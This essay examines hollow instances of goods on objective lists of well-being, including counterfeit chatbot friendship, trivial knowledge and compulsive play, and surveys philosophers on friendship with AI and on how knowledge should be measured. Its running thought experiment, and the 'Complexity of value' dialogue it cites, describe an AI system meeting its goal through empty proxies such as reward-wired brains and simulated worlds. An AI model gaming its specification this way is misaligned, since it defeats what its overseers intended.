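# Hollow instances of the goods on objective lists: counterfeit friendship, trivial knowledge and empty play

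## What is an objective list, and how could it be satisfied without delivering the goods?

An objective list theory is an account of what makes a person's life go well. It lists several things, such as friendship and knowledge, that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Philosophers have argued a good deal about which things belong on the list, but even when they agree, something can fit the description of a listed good and yet lack whatever made that good worth listing.

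Suppose an engineer gives a powerful computer system the goal of providing everyone with the goods on a short list: friendship, knowledge and play. The system supplies each person with a chatbot tailored to their tastes, an endless feed of true trivia and a compulsive game. By its own records it has succeeded, since each person learns hundreds of new facts a day, plays for hours and has a companion that never forgets their birthday. But these are hollow instances of friendship, knowledge and play, because the chatbot cares about no one, the facts were not worth learning and the players are hooked.

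### Three theories of well-being

Whether the system has failed depends on what well-being is. Philosophers use the word for what is good for a person in itself, and not only as a means to something else, so money and medicine do not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* also distinguishes well-being from moral value. A gift to charity may be morally good whether or not giving it is good for the giver.

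Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted theories of what is best for someone into three kinds, and this division has become standard. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one, which hedonists usually understand as the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want.

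Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists disagree about the engineer's system. If the chatbot, the trivia and the game please people as much as friends, study and real play would have, a hedonist has to conclude that nobody has lost anything. A desire theorist's answer depends on what people wanted. Somebody who wanted a friend and got a likeness of one has an unfulfilled desire, but somebody who has come to want only the chatbot does not. An objective list theorist can hold that both people are worse off than they might have been.

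Many people agree with that last verdict for the same reason that they would refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user the experience of, say, writing a great novel while the user writes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick run-through of the machine, since hedonists can try to explain away the intuition against using it. But a theorist who values real friendship over a pleasant imitation needs to explain what the imitation lacks, and putting the word "friendship" on a list doesn't explain that.

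In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Fletcher (2013) adapts a distinction of Roger Crisp's between enumerative theories, which specify the things that are good for people, and explanatory theories, which say why they are good. The Ten Commandments, for example, list wrong actions, while the theory that an action is wrong because God forbids it explains why they are wrong. Objective list theories are enumerative. Some list theorists add an explanation, such as that knowledge is good for people because it perfects human nature, but Fletcher sees no obligation to do so. He argues that all explanation stops somewhere, and that the hedonist cannot say much about why pleasure is good either. That is a fair reply to the charge that lists are arbitrary, but it leaves list theorists without help in doubtful cases. An explanation of why friendship is good would supply at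 least a rough test for new candidates, namely whether they have the feature that makes friendship good. With only the list, one has to judge each candidate directly.

### What is on the lists

One of the most comprehensive lists comes from the American philosopher William Frankena's 1973 textbook *Ethics*. Its eighteen entries include life, consciousness, activity, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, knowledge, beauty, virtue, self-expression, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Friendship shares an entry with love, affection and cooperation. Frankena was collecting candidates for intrinsic value, which is a wider category than well-being. A just distribution of goods, for example, is on his list but is not obviously good *for* any one person. He wrote that the entries overlap and that "others could be added". He also held that knowledge, power and the other entries have no value in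 themselves unless someone experiences them with some enjoyment or satisfaction.

Contemporary lists are shorter. Hooker (2021), in *Does Having Deep Personal Relationships Constitute an Element of Well-Being?*, describes what he considers perhaps the leading version, which follows Parfit and James Griffin. Its five elements are pleasure or enjoyment, important knowledge, significant achievement, autonomy, and deep personal relationships. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, lists "loving relationships" and "meaningful knowledge" along with autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Fletcher uses plain nouns (achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue) and leaves out knowledge.

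The adjectives in Hooker's list rule out some hollow instances. Without "important", the trivia feed would satisfy the entry for knowledge, and without "significant", finishing level 900 of the compulsive game would be an achievement like any other. Anyone who writes "important knowledge" concedes that some knowledge adds little or nothing to a life, so list theorists are already aware of the problem. But the adjective doesn't supply a standard of importance. An engineer who copies "important knowledge" into the system's goal still has to find a way to tell important facts from the others.

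### From missing goods to gaps in a definition

Play is on none of these four lists, so it illustrates the most familiar complaint against them, the omission objection, which is that any finite list of goods leaves out something of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy strictly requires a list to be complete, and traces this demand to Aristotle's idea that happiness lacks nothing. By that standard, a critic can defeat a list of only friendship and pleasure by showing that knowledge also makes people better off. The encyclopedia's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* finds a "conspicuous omission" even in Frankena's list of eighteen entries, the value that many people now see in wilderness and in animal species, but allows that Frankena might reply that an existing entry covers it.

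Fletcher describes a way to test whether a list is missing a good. The test compares two people who have the same goods, except that one also has a good that is not on the list. If their well-being seems unequal, that is some evidence for adding the extra good. For example, two people might be equal in friendship, pleasure, achievement and so on, but only one of them ever plays for the sake of playing. Anyone who judges that person better off has a reason to put play on the list. A defender of the shorter list can try to defeat this evidence by showing that an existing item already explains the judgement. Fletcher suggests that knowledge itself might not need its own place on the list, because when it seems good for someone, the benefit may come from achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue.

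People who raise the omission objection assume that the entries on the list are understood and look for missing ones. But a single entry tends to become a list too once it is defined. Hooker analyses a deep personal relationship into mutual understanding and strong mutual affection, and then analyses affection into being pleased when things go well for the other person, being motivated to benefit them, and being disposed to interpret them favourably and sometimes to act for their good. A cruder definition could leave any of these out, just as a list of friendship and pleasure leaves out knowledge. This raises the question of whether each item's definition is also a list with gaps and, if so, whether adding conditions ever closes them.

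Fletcher grants that his list still needs philosophical inquiry into the nature of its items, but replies that rival theories are in the same position, since hedonism still needs the correct theory of pleasure. This seems right as a defence of list theories against their competitors, but it doesn't help the engineer, who has to write something down before that inquiry is finished.

*Complexity of value*, an essay on how to specify goals for AI systems, takes Frankena's list as its example and doubts that many of the terms on it have simple definitions that separate their valuable forms from the rest. It illustrates this with an imagined dialogue in which a person tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and when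 corrected again, a human in a simulated world. The person objects that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship a good one to be happy about. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply. The dialogue shows how a question about one item on the list, happiness, turns into a question about the definition of another, friendship. The essay calls it a very bad example that may still convey an important intuition, and it is not evidence of how an actual system would behave.

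### Open texture

No amount of defining will close every gap, according to an argument from the philosophy of language. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture, which means that a concept can meet new cases that its past use does not settle. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether it applies.

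In Waismann's example, someone sees a cat, strokes it and hears it purr, but the creature later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Neither inspecting the animal more closely nor consulting a dictionary will settle whether it is an extraordinary cat or a member of a new species, because the people who shaped the use of the word "cat" never had to provide for such a thing.

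Open texture is different from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people already apply them in a fluctuating way to ordinary things. A more exact rule can remedy that. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man "tall" if and only if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. No such rule removes open texture, since nobody knows in advance where the next doubt will come from. Waismann thought that refining a definition goes on "without ever reaching a final stage" (quoted in Ogleznev 2022, *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*).

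Many philosophers exempt words for natural kinds from this account because they think science discovers the boundaries of those kinds. On their view, gold is the element with a certain atomic number, whatever people used to think. That exemption probably does not cover friendship or play. A more relevant criticism, one of several in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, is that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. If people also draw them by example and practice, friendship may have a boundary even without a complete definition.

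Shapiro and Roberts take the case closest to the chatbot from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. The word "mother" was not vague, but its normal use presupposed that the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and reared it (adoption and step-parents aside). Reproductive technology has separated these roles. "Friend" plausibly rests on a similar presupposition. Until recently, anything that could discuss a person's troubles with them, recall the details a year later and find comforting words was another human being, and so at least capable of caring. Software can now do all of this without any assurance that it cares.

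When a presupposition fails like this, according to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can decide whether the word applies to the new cases, let it take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". That is enough for most purposes, but perhaps not for a list of goods. Even if speakers agreed to call chatbots friends, it would still be an open question whether having a chatbot is good for a person in the way that having a friend is. "Friend" may in this respect be a thick concept, one that evaluates as well as describes.

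### Counterfeit and trivial instances

A gap in a definition does little harm while people apply the definition with common sense. The trouble in the engineer's case comes from giving the definition to an optimizer, a system that searches many possible outcomes for those that score highest on a stated goal. The score usually depends on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, such as hours of conversation for friendship, facts recalled for knowledge, or minutes of attention for play. People rely on proxies too. Hooker suspects that many treat a shared history as a proxy for mutual understanding because a shared history nearly always produces it. But he points out that one can exist without the other, since two people may spend years together failing to understand each other or making each other miserable.

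Hollow instances that score well in this way are of two kinds. The first is the counterfeit, which resembles the good but is not a case of it. Hooker describes a man, Ivor, whose long shared history with Natasha has convinced him that she wants his life to go well for his own sake. But she cares about his welfare only so far as it serves her other concerns. Hooker concludes that she was never his friend, because her concern for him is of the wrong kind. Ivor's false belief does not itself rule out the friendship, since friends can be mistaken about each other in many ways.

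The ordinary concept of a friend already excludes Natasha, so this case does not involve open texture. She counts as Ivor's friend only under a poor definition, which requires shared history, frequent contact and kind behaviour but omits concern for the other person's own sake. The remedy is to add this condition to the definition. Ranking friendships by their worth would not help, because Ivor and Natasha have no friendship to rank.

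A trivial instance is a real case of the good with little or no worth. John Rawls made famous the example of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who, knowing all her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Philosophers use the example against desire theories, but it also shows how knowledge can be trivial. If she counts the blades on a lawn correctly, she has knowledge by any ordinary standard, because her belief is true and she has excellent grounds for it. A definition of knowledge that excluded it would be mistaken. The list theorist instead needs a measure of worth that explains why this fact is worth less to her than a theorem would be, and whether a million such facts would add up to anything. An optimizer with no such measure will just count facts, and facts about grass are easy to collect. People may still disagree about what the mathematician's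 life is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the example as a point where argument runs out, and where some will go on insisting that the life of counting is the best one for her if she is informed and free of neurosis.

The distinction does not line up neatly with the items on the list. A feed of plausible falsehoods gives its readers counterfeit knowledge, and two neighbours who nod to each other over a fence have a real but very slight relationship. Hooker's word "deep" covers both problems, because a deep relationship requires a certain kind of concern and a certain degree of understanding and affection, on a scale with no sharp lines. The compulsive game is harder to place. Players who can no longer stop may not be playing at all, in which case the engineer has to revise the definition of play. Or their play may be real but very poor, in which case the engineer can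 keep the definition but needs a way of ranking games.

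## What does friendship require that a simulated companion lacks?

Whether the engineer's chatbot is a counterfeit friend depends on what friendship requires. Most philosophical accounts start from Aristotle, who distinguished three kinds of friendship. In a friendship of utility, people value each other for some advantage, such as the benefits of a friend's wealth. In a friendship of pleasure, they value each other's company, as regular tennis partners might. In a friendship of virtue, two good people value each other's character and wish each other well because of it. Aristotle thought only virtue friendship was complete, and that it was rare because it requires good character and takes a long time to form.

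Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, assume that a person can have a friendship of utility or pleasure with a chatbot, which is easy to accept because chatbots are often useful and entertaining. But they consider virtue friendship too demanding a model of real friendship. People who lack honesty or courage still make real friends, and few friends meet in order to improve each other's characters. Most contemporary philosophers make the more modest demand that friends care about each other for the other's own sake. Natasha did not meet this condition in Hooker's example.

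Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, add that friends know about and welcome this mutual care, and that they share some part of their lives. They explain caring for someone's own sake by contrast with a heartless vet, who treats animals excellently but only for the money, and would just as readily harm them if that paid better. Anyone who discovered that a friend saw them this way would stop thinking of that person as a friend, however kind that person had been. This care doesn't have to amount to devotion, though. Between colleagues it is often weak, and may depend on circumstances, without being fake.

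### Feeling befriended

A hedonist might say that the experience of having friends is what matters. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, listed "making a friend" among the experiences his machine could supply. He thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, to be a certain sort of person and to be in contact with a reality that nobody made. But the machine is an imprecise test of friendship's value, because its user lacks friends and also does nothing and meets nobody.

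In 1989 Nozick described a man who lives happily among real people and never finds out that his friends only pretend to admire his artistic work and snicker behind his back, that his partner has secret affairs, and that his children detest him. According to Nozick, few parents would wish this life on a child, because people want to be loved, not merely to enjoy believing that they are.

Shelly Kagan's well-known version compares two businessmen whose lives felt exactly alike and who died equally content, although only one of them really had his family's love and his community's respect. Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, objects that the comparison is unfair. Nobody should be completely certain that only experiences matter, so a sensible person will choose the life without deception when both lives feel the same. He also doubts that people can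 imagine so much deceit having no effect on experience, since an unloving wife's hugs would probably lack some tenderness. He instead offers the case of Jenny, an atheist who loves discussing atheism with her husband, Fred. Fred secretly becomes religious and hides it all his life for her sake. His new faith also makes him a more attentive husband, so the deception leaves Jenny happier than she would otherwise have been. In this case, it is much less obvious that the deception made her life worse.

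These objections weaken the businessman's case as a refutation of hedonism. They weaken the point about friendship less, because Fred loves Jenny throughout, so she has a loving marriage despite the deception. The businessman never had such a relationship, and the deception only kept him from noticing. A hedonist can accept that he had no real friends and deny only that this was bad for him. Someone who understands what a chatbot is may not be deceived, but they still lack what the businessman lacked if nobody is there to care about them.

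### Helton's argument

In her blog post *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, the philosopher Grace Helton (2026) applies the condition of mutual care to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Her premise, which she calls the caring constraint, is that two individuals can be friends only if each cares about the other for the other's sake, and only if this caring disposes each to provide care for the other, again for the other's sake.

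The model fails the first part. Helton allows that a chatbot can provide a sort of care, since its reassuring words may do someone good. But she holds that it does not care about anyone, because it lacks consciousness, passions and a richly evaluative view of the world. She notes that few theorists seriously propose that current language models have these things.

More surprisingly, she argues that the human fails too. People do become passionately attached to chatbots and want to benefit them, but providing care for something's own sake means furthering its non-derivative interests, those it has in its own right. A car can run well or badly, and an owner who has it serviced is in one sense taking care of it, but the car's "interest" in being serviced derives from people's needs and from the kind of artefact it is. Helton supposes that the same is true of a language model, which functions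 well when it produces convincing conversation. If so, nobody can provide care for the model's own sake, because it has no interests in its own right.

Helton holds an externalist view of caring dispositions, on which having one depends partly on what the care is directed at. She rejects the internalist reading, on which a disposition is a fact about the person who has it, so that someone who would sit up all night comforting her chatbot has a caring disposition whether or not the chatbot can benefit. Helton argues that people value friendship as a form of reciprocity, and that the deepest reciprocity involves both one party's readiness to give care and the other's vulnerability. An internalist reading would leave out the other's vulnerability.

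She doesn't strictly need this step to show that chatbots are not friends, since it is enough that they don't care. But the step helps against philosophers who accept this and still defend one-sided friendships. Nancy Jecker, for example, uses "e-friendship" for affection toward a robot that cannot return it. Lott and Hasselberger also reply to Jecker that such affection is not the care of a friend. They argue that a chatbot is like a car rather than a camel. Cars and camels both have parts with functions, and things can be good or bad for both. But nobody can say what is good for a car without knowing what people use cars for, whereas a camel's heart and lungs serve the camel's life, whatever use people make of it.

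A defender of chatbots might answer that users love the character and not the software. Lott and Hasselberger respond by imagining Lamentbot, a program that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. A virus that made the character cheerful would break the program, so what is good for the software can differ from what would be good for the character. But they argue that the character is also a tool, because its designers made it miserable to serve the therapists' purposes.

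Lott and Hasselberger differ from Helton on users who wrongly believe that a chatbot has a life of its own. They accept that such a user can intelligibly care about the chatbot for its own sake, just as someone can fear a harmless bottle they believe is full of poison. On Helton's externalist reading, even this user lacks the disposition that friendship requires.

### Do language models have interests?

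Helton writes that she is "presuming" that language models lack non-derivative interests. Daniel, a commenter on the post, replied that everything seems to depend on this presumption. He asked why having desires that might or might not be satisfied wouldn't be enough to give a model interests, and, if she is confident that it has no desires, where that confidence comes from.

Another commenter, Symon, defended her by arguing that if the functions that models learn to optimise can explain their behaviour, there is no need to add desires. Helton agreed, and suggested a version for AI of Morgan's canon, the rule in animal psychology against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one will do. She added that she probably believes something stronger, that desires require experiences such as pleasure and pain, which language models don't have. She compared the models to the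 human visual system, which learns, makes roughly probabilistic predictions and gives different weights to different things, but which nobody should credit with desires.

The visual system is a good example of complex learning without desire, but it doesn't settle whether language models have desires, because they also do things no visual system does, such as stating preferences and arguing for them. And if desire requires experience, Daniel can ask the same question about experience. Helton can therefore conclude only that if current models have no interests and no concern for anyone, a chatbot is a counterfeit friend and not merely a poor one. The argument would not apply to a future system that had both interests and concern for others.

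### Why an imitation might be worse than nothing

In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, Helton (2026) argues that some relationships with chatbots are bad in themselves, apart from the effects that researchers have begun to measure in trials of companion chatbots. She calls these pseudo-friendships, a term she limits to relationships in which a person tries to exercise their capacity for friendship on a language model, so a shy person who practises conversation with a chatbot is not in one. A person who knows that the chatbot doesn't care may still be in a pseudo-friendship, because they can go on experiencing the relationship as mutual.

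Helton starts from the claim that the capacity for friendship is one of the centrally valuable human capacities, along with those for knowledge and bodily autonomy, and is valuable even in people who don't value it. She then claims that it is bad in itself for something to obstruct a person in exercising such a capacity. If someone keeps blocking another person's way along the pavement, this is bad apart from its consequences, even though the other person can still walk elsewhere. A person in a pseudo-friendship is trying to exercise the capacity for friendship and cannot succeed, because of what a language model is. Helton compares this with pseudo-science, whose faulty methods thwart a person who is sincerely trying to learn something.

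Helton doesn't conclude that every pseudo-friendship is bad overall, since relief from loneliness may outweigh the harm for an isolated person. But on her view, even a lonely person with no other prospects of friendship loses something by using a counterfeit friend, and that loss has to be weighed against the relief. An objective list theorist doesn't have to accept this, and could say that the counterfeit simply adds nothing under "friendship".

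Another commenter, Luke, questioned whether blocking a capacity is always bad. If he ties his own legs together as performance art, he can't walk, but nothing bad seems to have happened, because he is doing what he means to do. Someone who knowingly treats a chatbot as a friend for comfort seems to be in the same position. Luke thought blocking someone's way is wrong because it thwarts what they are, on reflection, trying to do.

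Helton could reply that her definition covers only people who really attempt friendship, but then it may cover few users who know that their companion is simulated. In a 2025 thesis, Ruby Jean Hornsby distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend, whom she considers delusional, from users who only imagine it and are playing make-believe. The second group is probably not attempting friendship, so there is no attempt to thwart. Helton's argument best fits people in between, who know that nobody is there but can't help feeling that somebody is, and so reach out.

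### The case for robot friends

The philosopher John Danaher defends friendship with robots in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He sets out four conditions that philosophers often place on virtue friendship. Friends must share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals and interact in many different settings. Critics say that robots fail these conditions because they have no inner life to share, imitate feelings they lack, are too unlike people to be equals and can do only a few things. Danaher answers that future robots may meet all four conditions, and that meeting the last seems quite likely.

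His bolder answer is that a robot need only behave as though it met them. He argues that nobody has direct access to a friend's mind and that "all we ever have to go on is their performance". If such evidence is good enough between people, a robot that performed just as well could be a friend too. His fuller treatment, *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), also concludes that people can reasonably consider robots their virtue friends.

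This argument infers what friendship is from how people recognise it. The supposed friends of Nozick's deceived man behaved exactly like friends whenever he was present, so if behaviour were enough, he would have had friends. Danaher points out that people betray and manipulate each other too, and that a robot that did so would be no worse. That may be true, but a friend's betrayal hurts partly because it shows that the friend's earlier behaviour did not reflect real care.

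Danaher admits that his claim about performance is "a tough sell" and puts more weight on the point that a relationship can fall short of the ideal and still be worth having. Soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a military funeral with a 21-gun salute, because it had saved their lives many times and they felt it had a personality. Friendships of utility and pleasure can be one-sided, so people can have them with robots, provided they keep the different kinds of friendship separate. Danaher's IEET essay also suggests that robots might improve some human friendships. When one friend depends on the other for daily care, the two are not on an equal footing, and a robot that took over some of the care could help restore equality.

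Helen Ryland argues in *It’s Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (2021) that friendship comes in degrees, so people can already have some degree of it with social robots. Lott and Hasselberger reply that even a small degree of friendship requires mutual good will, and that designing a robot to be harmless does not give it good will.

Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher of well-being, accepts much of what both sides say. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* (2026), she describes the ideal friendship as close and enjoyable, between two people who do things together and each care about the other for the other's sake. Chatbots cannot be ideal friends because, at least for now, they cannot care. But many human friendships that fall short of the ideal are still good for something, and chatbots too can be fun, give useful advice or help people get better at talking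 to their human friends. Still, Tiberius thinks a world where chatbots replaced human relationships would be a dystopia, however much fun the chatbots were.

An objective list theorist can accept this and classify each benefit correctly. Enjoyable conversation with a chatbot counts as pleasure, which most of the lists include. Useful advice, like medicine, is valuable only as a means. The engineer can truthfully say that the chatbot provided some pleasure, but would be wrong to count the same hours as friendship.

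### Companions made to measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a different complaint about artificial companions in *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009). He criticises a half-joking utopia in which everyone lives in a volcano lair with "catgirls", meaning romantic partners who are not sentient. His main objection is that life would become simpler. He considers love perhaps the most complicated thing people do, because it entangles each person's feelings with those of another mind. He argues that men and women did not evolve to make each other happy, and that this causes much of the frustration in relationships. But he would rather adjust human desires and behaviour slightly than give up "the complexity and interest of loving someone who isn't tailored to your desires".

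Helton objects that nobody is there, while Yudkowsky objects mainly that the companion is too easy. A companion can have one of these faults without the other. A commenter called Steppenwolf gave the example of a chess computer, which has no feelings but plays to win. The world's best player might find it a more interesting opponent than any human, and would be right to, because the games would be better. Similarly, a companion designed for its partner's long-term flourishing might be more demanding than a human partner, and would be an improvement if complexity were all that mattered.

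Yudkowsky replied that such a companion's partner would either sympathise with something that has no feelings, through self-deception or a change in values, or lose human sympathy altogether. This comes close to Helton's objection. He did not argue that the companion would still be too simple, which suggests that complexity was never his only worry. He wants the complexity to come from another mind, not just from something like chess.

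Other commenters proposed sentient companions made to order, which Yudkowsky had set aside as raising a different class of objections. They are the hardest case for an account based on care, because such a companion could have its own feelings and interests, and its affection could be real.

### Testing a definition

Suppose the engineer now tries to define "friend" in a way that excludes the chatbot. The crudest definition requires only that a friend behave like one. Natasha meets this requirement, as does a con artist who is good company for months before robbing the victim. The same requirement might exclude real friends who behave badly for good reasons. Weijers and Munn imagine Shelly, whose friend Charlie has lost a loved one. Shelly feels so much for Charlie that she is too distraught to help, and may need as much support as he does.

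The engineer therefore adds that a friend must really care. This excludes Natasha and the con artist, but "care" is ambiguous. If caring means having warm feelings, the requirement also excludes people with depersonalisation disorder, which can leave them unable to feel love. One person who had recovered from it described knowing "academically" that they loved their family. Weijers and Munn conclude that friendship requires no particular feelings, only that both parties wish each other well and that their interactions are mostly rewarding. But they also argue that Replika, a companion chatbot, already meets this standard because its makers programmed it to benefit its users. If having such a goal counts as wishing someone well, the standard doesn't exclude the chatbot. Caring is probably better understood as valuing the other person for their own sake, with or without the usual emotions.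 People with depersonalisation disorder can do that, and it takes more than a programmed goal. Helton and Daniel disagreed about how much more.

A sentient companion made to order would pass even on this reading. Someone who finds its devotion hollow may want to add the condition that nobody built the friend to care, but this excludes too much. Breeders have made dogs gentle so that they will be good companions, and some parents use IVF to have a child with whom they hope to share a loving relationship. Weijers and Munn add that genes and upbringing "programme" everyone to care about certain kinds of people. The condition would also wrongly admit a companion whose fawning devotion arose by accident in training, while excluding an identical one that somebody had designed. Lott and Hasselberger, who discuss the dogs and the IVF children, think what matters is that the result is a living being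 and not a mere tool.

That suggests a friend must have a life of its own. If this is read loosely, a company could fake it by giving its chatbot an invented job, a difficult sister and evenings when it is too busy to talk, all to make it more appealing. The loose reading could also exclude a bedridden man who has little in his life besides one visitor, though he may be an excellent friend to that visitor. Helton's notion of non-derivative interests works better in both cases. The man has interests of his own however little he does. The chatbot's invented life gives it none, if Helton's presumption about language models is right.

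If a friend must value the other person for their own sake and have interests of their own, the engineer's chatbot is not a friend, on that same presumption. These requirements don't exclude a sentient companion whose designers chose its tastes and temperament so that its interests never conflict with its owner's. Yudkowsky's complaint still applies to this companion, because its owner never has to adjust to anyone. But a further requirement that friends not suit each other too well would also exclude some lucky human couples, and Yudkowsky is glad for people who have found a perfect mate. It may be better to accept that the companion is a friend and ask how much such an undemanding friendship is worth.

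## When is knowledge too trivial to be worth having?

Unlike the chatbot's friendship, the knowledge people get from the engineer's trivia feed is real. The facts are true, and readers have good reason to believe them. If this knowledge does them little good, that must be because of which facts they learn. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have a standard argument that some truths are worth much less than others.

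### The trivial truths argument

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, presents the argument as a choice between two doors. Behind one is a truth about how many millimetres separate two grains of sand, and behind the other is the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Anyone who wants to find things out would choose the second door. Neither statement is truer than the other, so the preference seems to be for something besides truth. Philosophers who use the argument conclude that truth is not the only goal of inquiry, or not the only thing that makes a belief good from a purely intellectual point of view.

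Treanor quotes several versions of the argument that some truths are worth more than others. Michael DePaul compares the beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory, and the evidence for it, with a set of justified true beliefs about simple sums and whatever is passing through one's mind. He suspects that most people would call the scientific beliefs better, although both sets contain the same number of truths. William Alston remarks that if people's only intellectual goal were to collect as many truths as possible, they could do no better than to memorise telephone directories. He therefore limits the goal to truths about things that interest us or are important to us. Susan Haack divides the goal into two parts, truth and interest-or-importance, and warns that they can conflict, because truths are much easier to get for someone who doesn't mind trivial ones.

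These philosophers are discussing what makes a belief good as a belief, which may differ from what makes a life good for the person living it. But if they are right, list theorists such as Hooker have a reason to write "important knowledge" rather than just "knowledge".

### Counting sentences

Treanor agrees that the truth about stars is the better choice, and allows that inquiry may have goals other than truth. But he objects that the argument doesn't show that it has other goals, because it assumes that both doors hide the same amount of truth. Suppose one door hides the truth that Affan has a daughter, and the other hides the truth that he has a daughter and a son. An inquirer would prefer the second door, but only because it hides more truth.

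Treanor argues that grammar is a poor guide to how much a sentence contains, so the "and" in the statement about both children doesn't show that it contains two truths while the statements about sand and stars contain one each. The statement about sand implies that each of the two things exists and that each is a grain of sand, so it could count as one truth, or three, or five. Bertrand Russell said that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive. Someone who knows that John is a bachelor knows more than someone who knows only that John is male, although neither sentence contains an "and". According to Treanor, counting sentences to measure truth is even less reliable than counting swigs to measure whisky, because swigs are at least roughly the same size.

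Choosing knowledge about the stars over knowledge about the sand may therefore just be choosing more truth. Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, makes the same point about gold miners, who prefer flakes to dust, nuggets to flakes and veins to nuggets. Every piece is equally gold, and the miners prefer the larger ones because they contain more of it.

If this is right, a list theorist may be able to list "knowledge" rather than "important knowledge", as long as the engineer measures how much people know instead of counting facts. Somebody who spent a year measuring the gaps between grains of sand would have learned very little.

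### What would measure an amount of knowledge?

Much of *The Measure of Knowledge* argues against measuring knowledge by counting truths. There are presumably infinitely many truths, so a person is ignorant of infinitely many at both ten and forty. If ignorance were the number of truths a person doesn't know, they would be as ignorant at forty as they were at ten.

Counting truths also gives the wrong result when the numbers are finite. Treanor imagines two people with extraordinary minds, Smith and Jones. Smith travels the world and comes to know everything in the thirty-volume *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, pulling out a crude tape measure again and again and remembering each reading. When Smith learns how plants turn carbon dioxide into organic compounds, Jones learns that on pull number 25,234,344 the tape read around 43 inches. Jones works so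 fast that he learns as many truths as Smith, even if each of Smith's discoveries breaks down into many smaller ones. Yet at the end he is still almost wholly ignorant, and readers of the trivia feed are becoming like him.

Treanor thinks Smith knows more because Smith's picture of the world is much more like the world. The quality of a picture, like that of a copy, depends on which properties it shares with the original. Mount Everest shares infinitely many properties with an apple (neither has been to Jupiter, for example), so someone trying to duplicate an apple one property at a time could copy any number of them and end up with a mountain.

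Treanor considers making this more exact with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On this measure, a person knows more when all the possibilities they can't rule out are closer to the actual world. Learning that there are electrons rules out some very remote possibilities, while learning that a shirt has an even number of threads hardly brings the remaining ones any closer. But the truths of mathematics hold in every possible world, so learning a theorem wouldn't increase how much anyone knows. Treanor therefore falls back on similarity itself, and says that how much a person knows depends on how similar the world is to the way their knowledge represents it.

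He admits that similarity is not well understood and calls his proposal "as much a retreat as an advance". A philosopher can reasonably stop there, since similarity needs explaining anyway and the proposal reduces two problems to one. But an engineer building a system to make people's pictures of the world as accurate as possible needs to know how much similarity in each respect counts. If knowing the tape measure's readings counts for as much as knowing about photosynthesis, Jones does as well as Smith.

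The amount of knowledge may also be the wrong thing to measure. Treanor distinguishes how much a truth adds to someone's knowledge from how interesting or useful it is, which depends on who the person is and what they want. A woman may gain more from learning that her estranged father has forgiven her than from learning how stars form, even if the latter adds far more to her knowledge. A list theorist who agrees needs a way to measure the worth of knowledge, not just its amount.

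### Generality

When the philosopher Thomas Hurka interviewed unsuccessfully for a job at Harvard, the question arose whether it is intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on Coney Island beach. He says he could have answered it better. In *Degrees of Value in Knowledge and Achievement*, a lecture he gave in Oxford in 2024, he answers that it is good, but only minimally. Trying to find out would almost always be a mistake, because the same effort could go into something better.

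On Hurka's account, the value of what a person knows depends on how many truths they know and how significant each one is. Significance is a matter of generality, which takes two forms. A truth has intrinsic generality if it concerns many objects at many times and places. The laws of motion govern everything everywhere, while a fact about the blades of grass on a lawn concerns one lawn at one time. If this value rose in proportion to the number of objects, a scientific law would be worth implausibly more than any particular fact, so Hurka concludes that each increase in generality adds less value than the one before and that the total has an upper limit.

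A truth's relative generality depends on how many other truths the person has actually used it to explain. Hurka illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which each known truth is worth one unit, plus one more for every other truth it has helped the person to explain. Seven unconnected facts are then worth 7. If one of the seven explains the other six, it is worth 7 and the whole set is worth 13. If that one instead explains two truths directly, and each of those explains two more, the set is worth 17, because the truth at the top is still worth 7, the two in the middle 3 each and the four at the bottom 1 each. This makes a body of knowledge an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts would have alone.

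The two forms of generality often go together, but not always. Hurka once came across a pond north of Toronto that university biologists were studying. Their subject was tiny, but they could explain how changes in the water's temperature affected one species after another. People can likewise have valuable understanding of a friend's personality, car engines or the pop music of the 1960s. As Moore (2024) points out in *Event Summary*, the measure is purely formal, so knowledge of good things is no better than equally general knowledge of bad ones.

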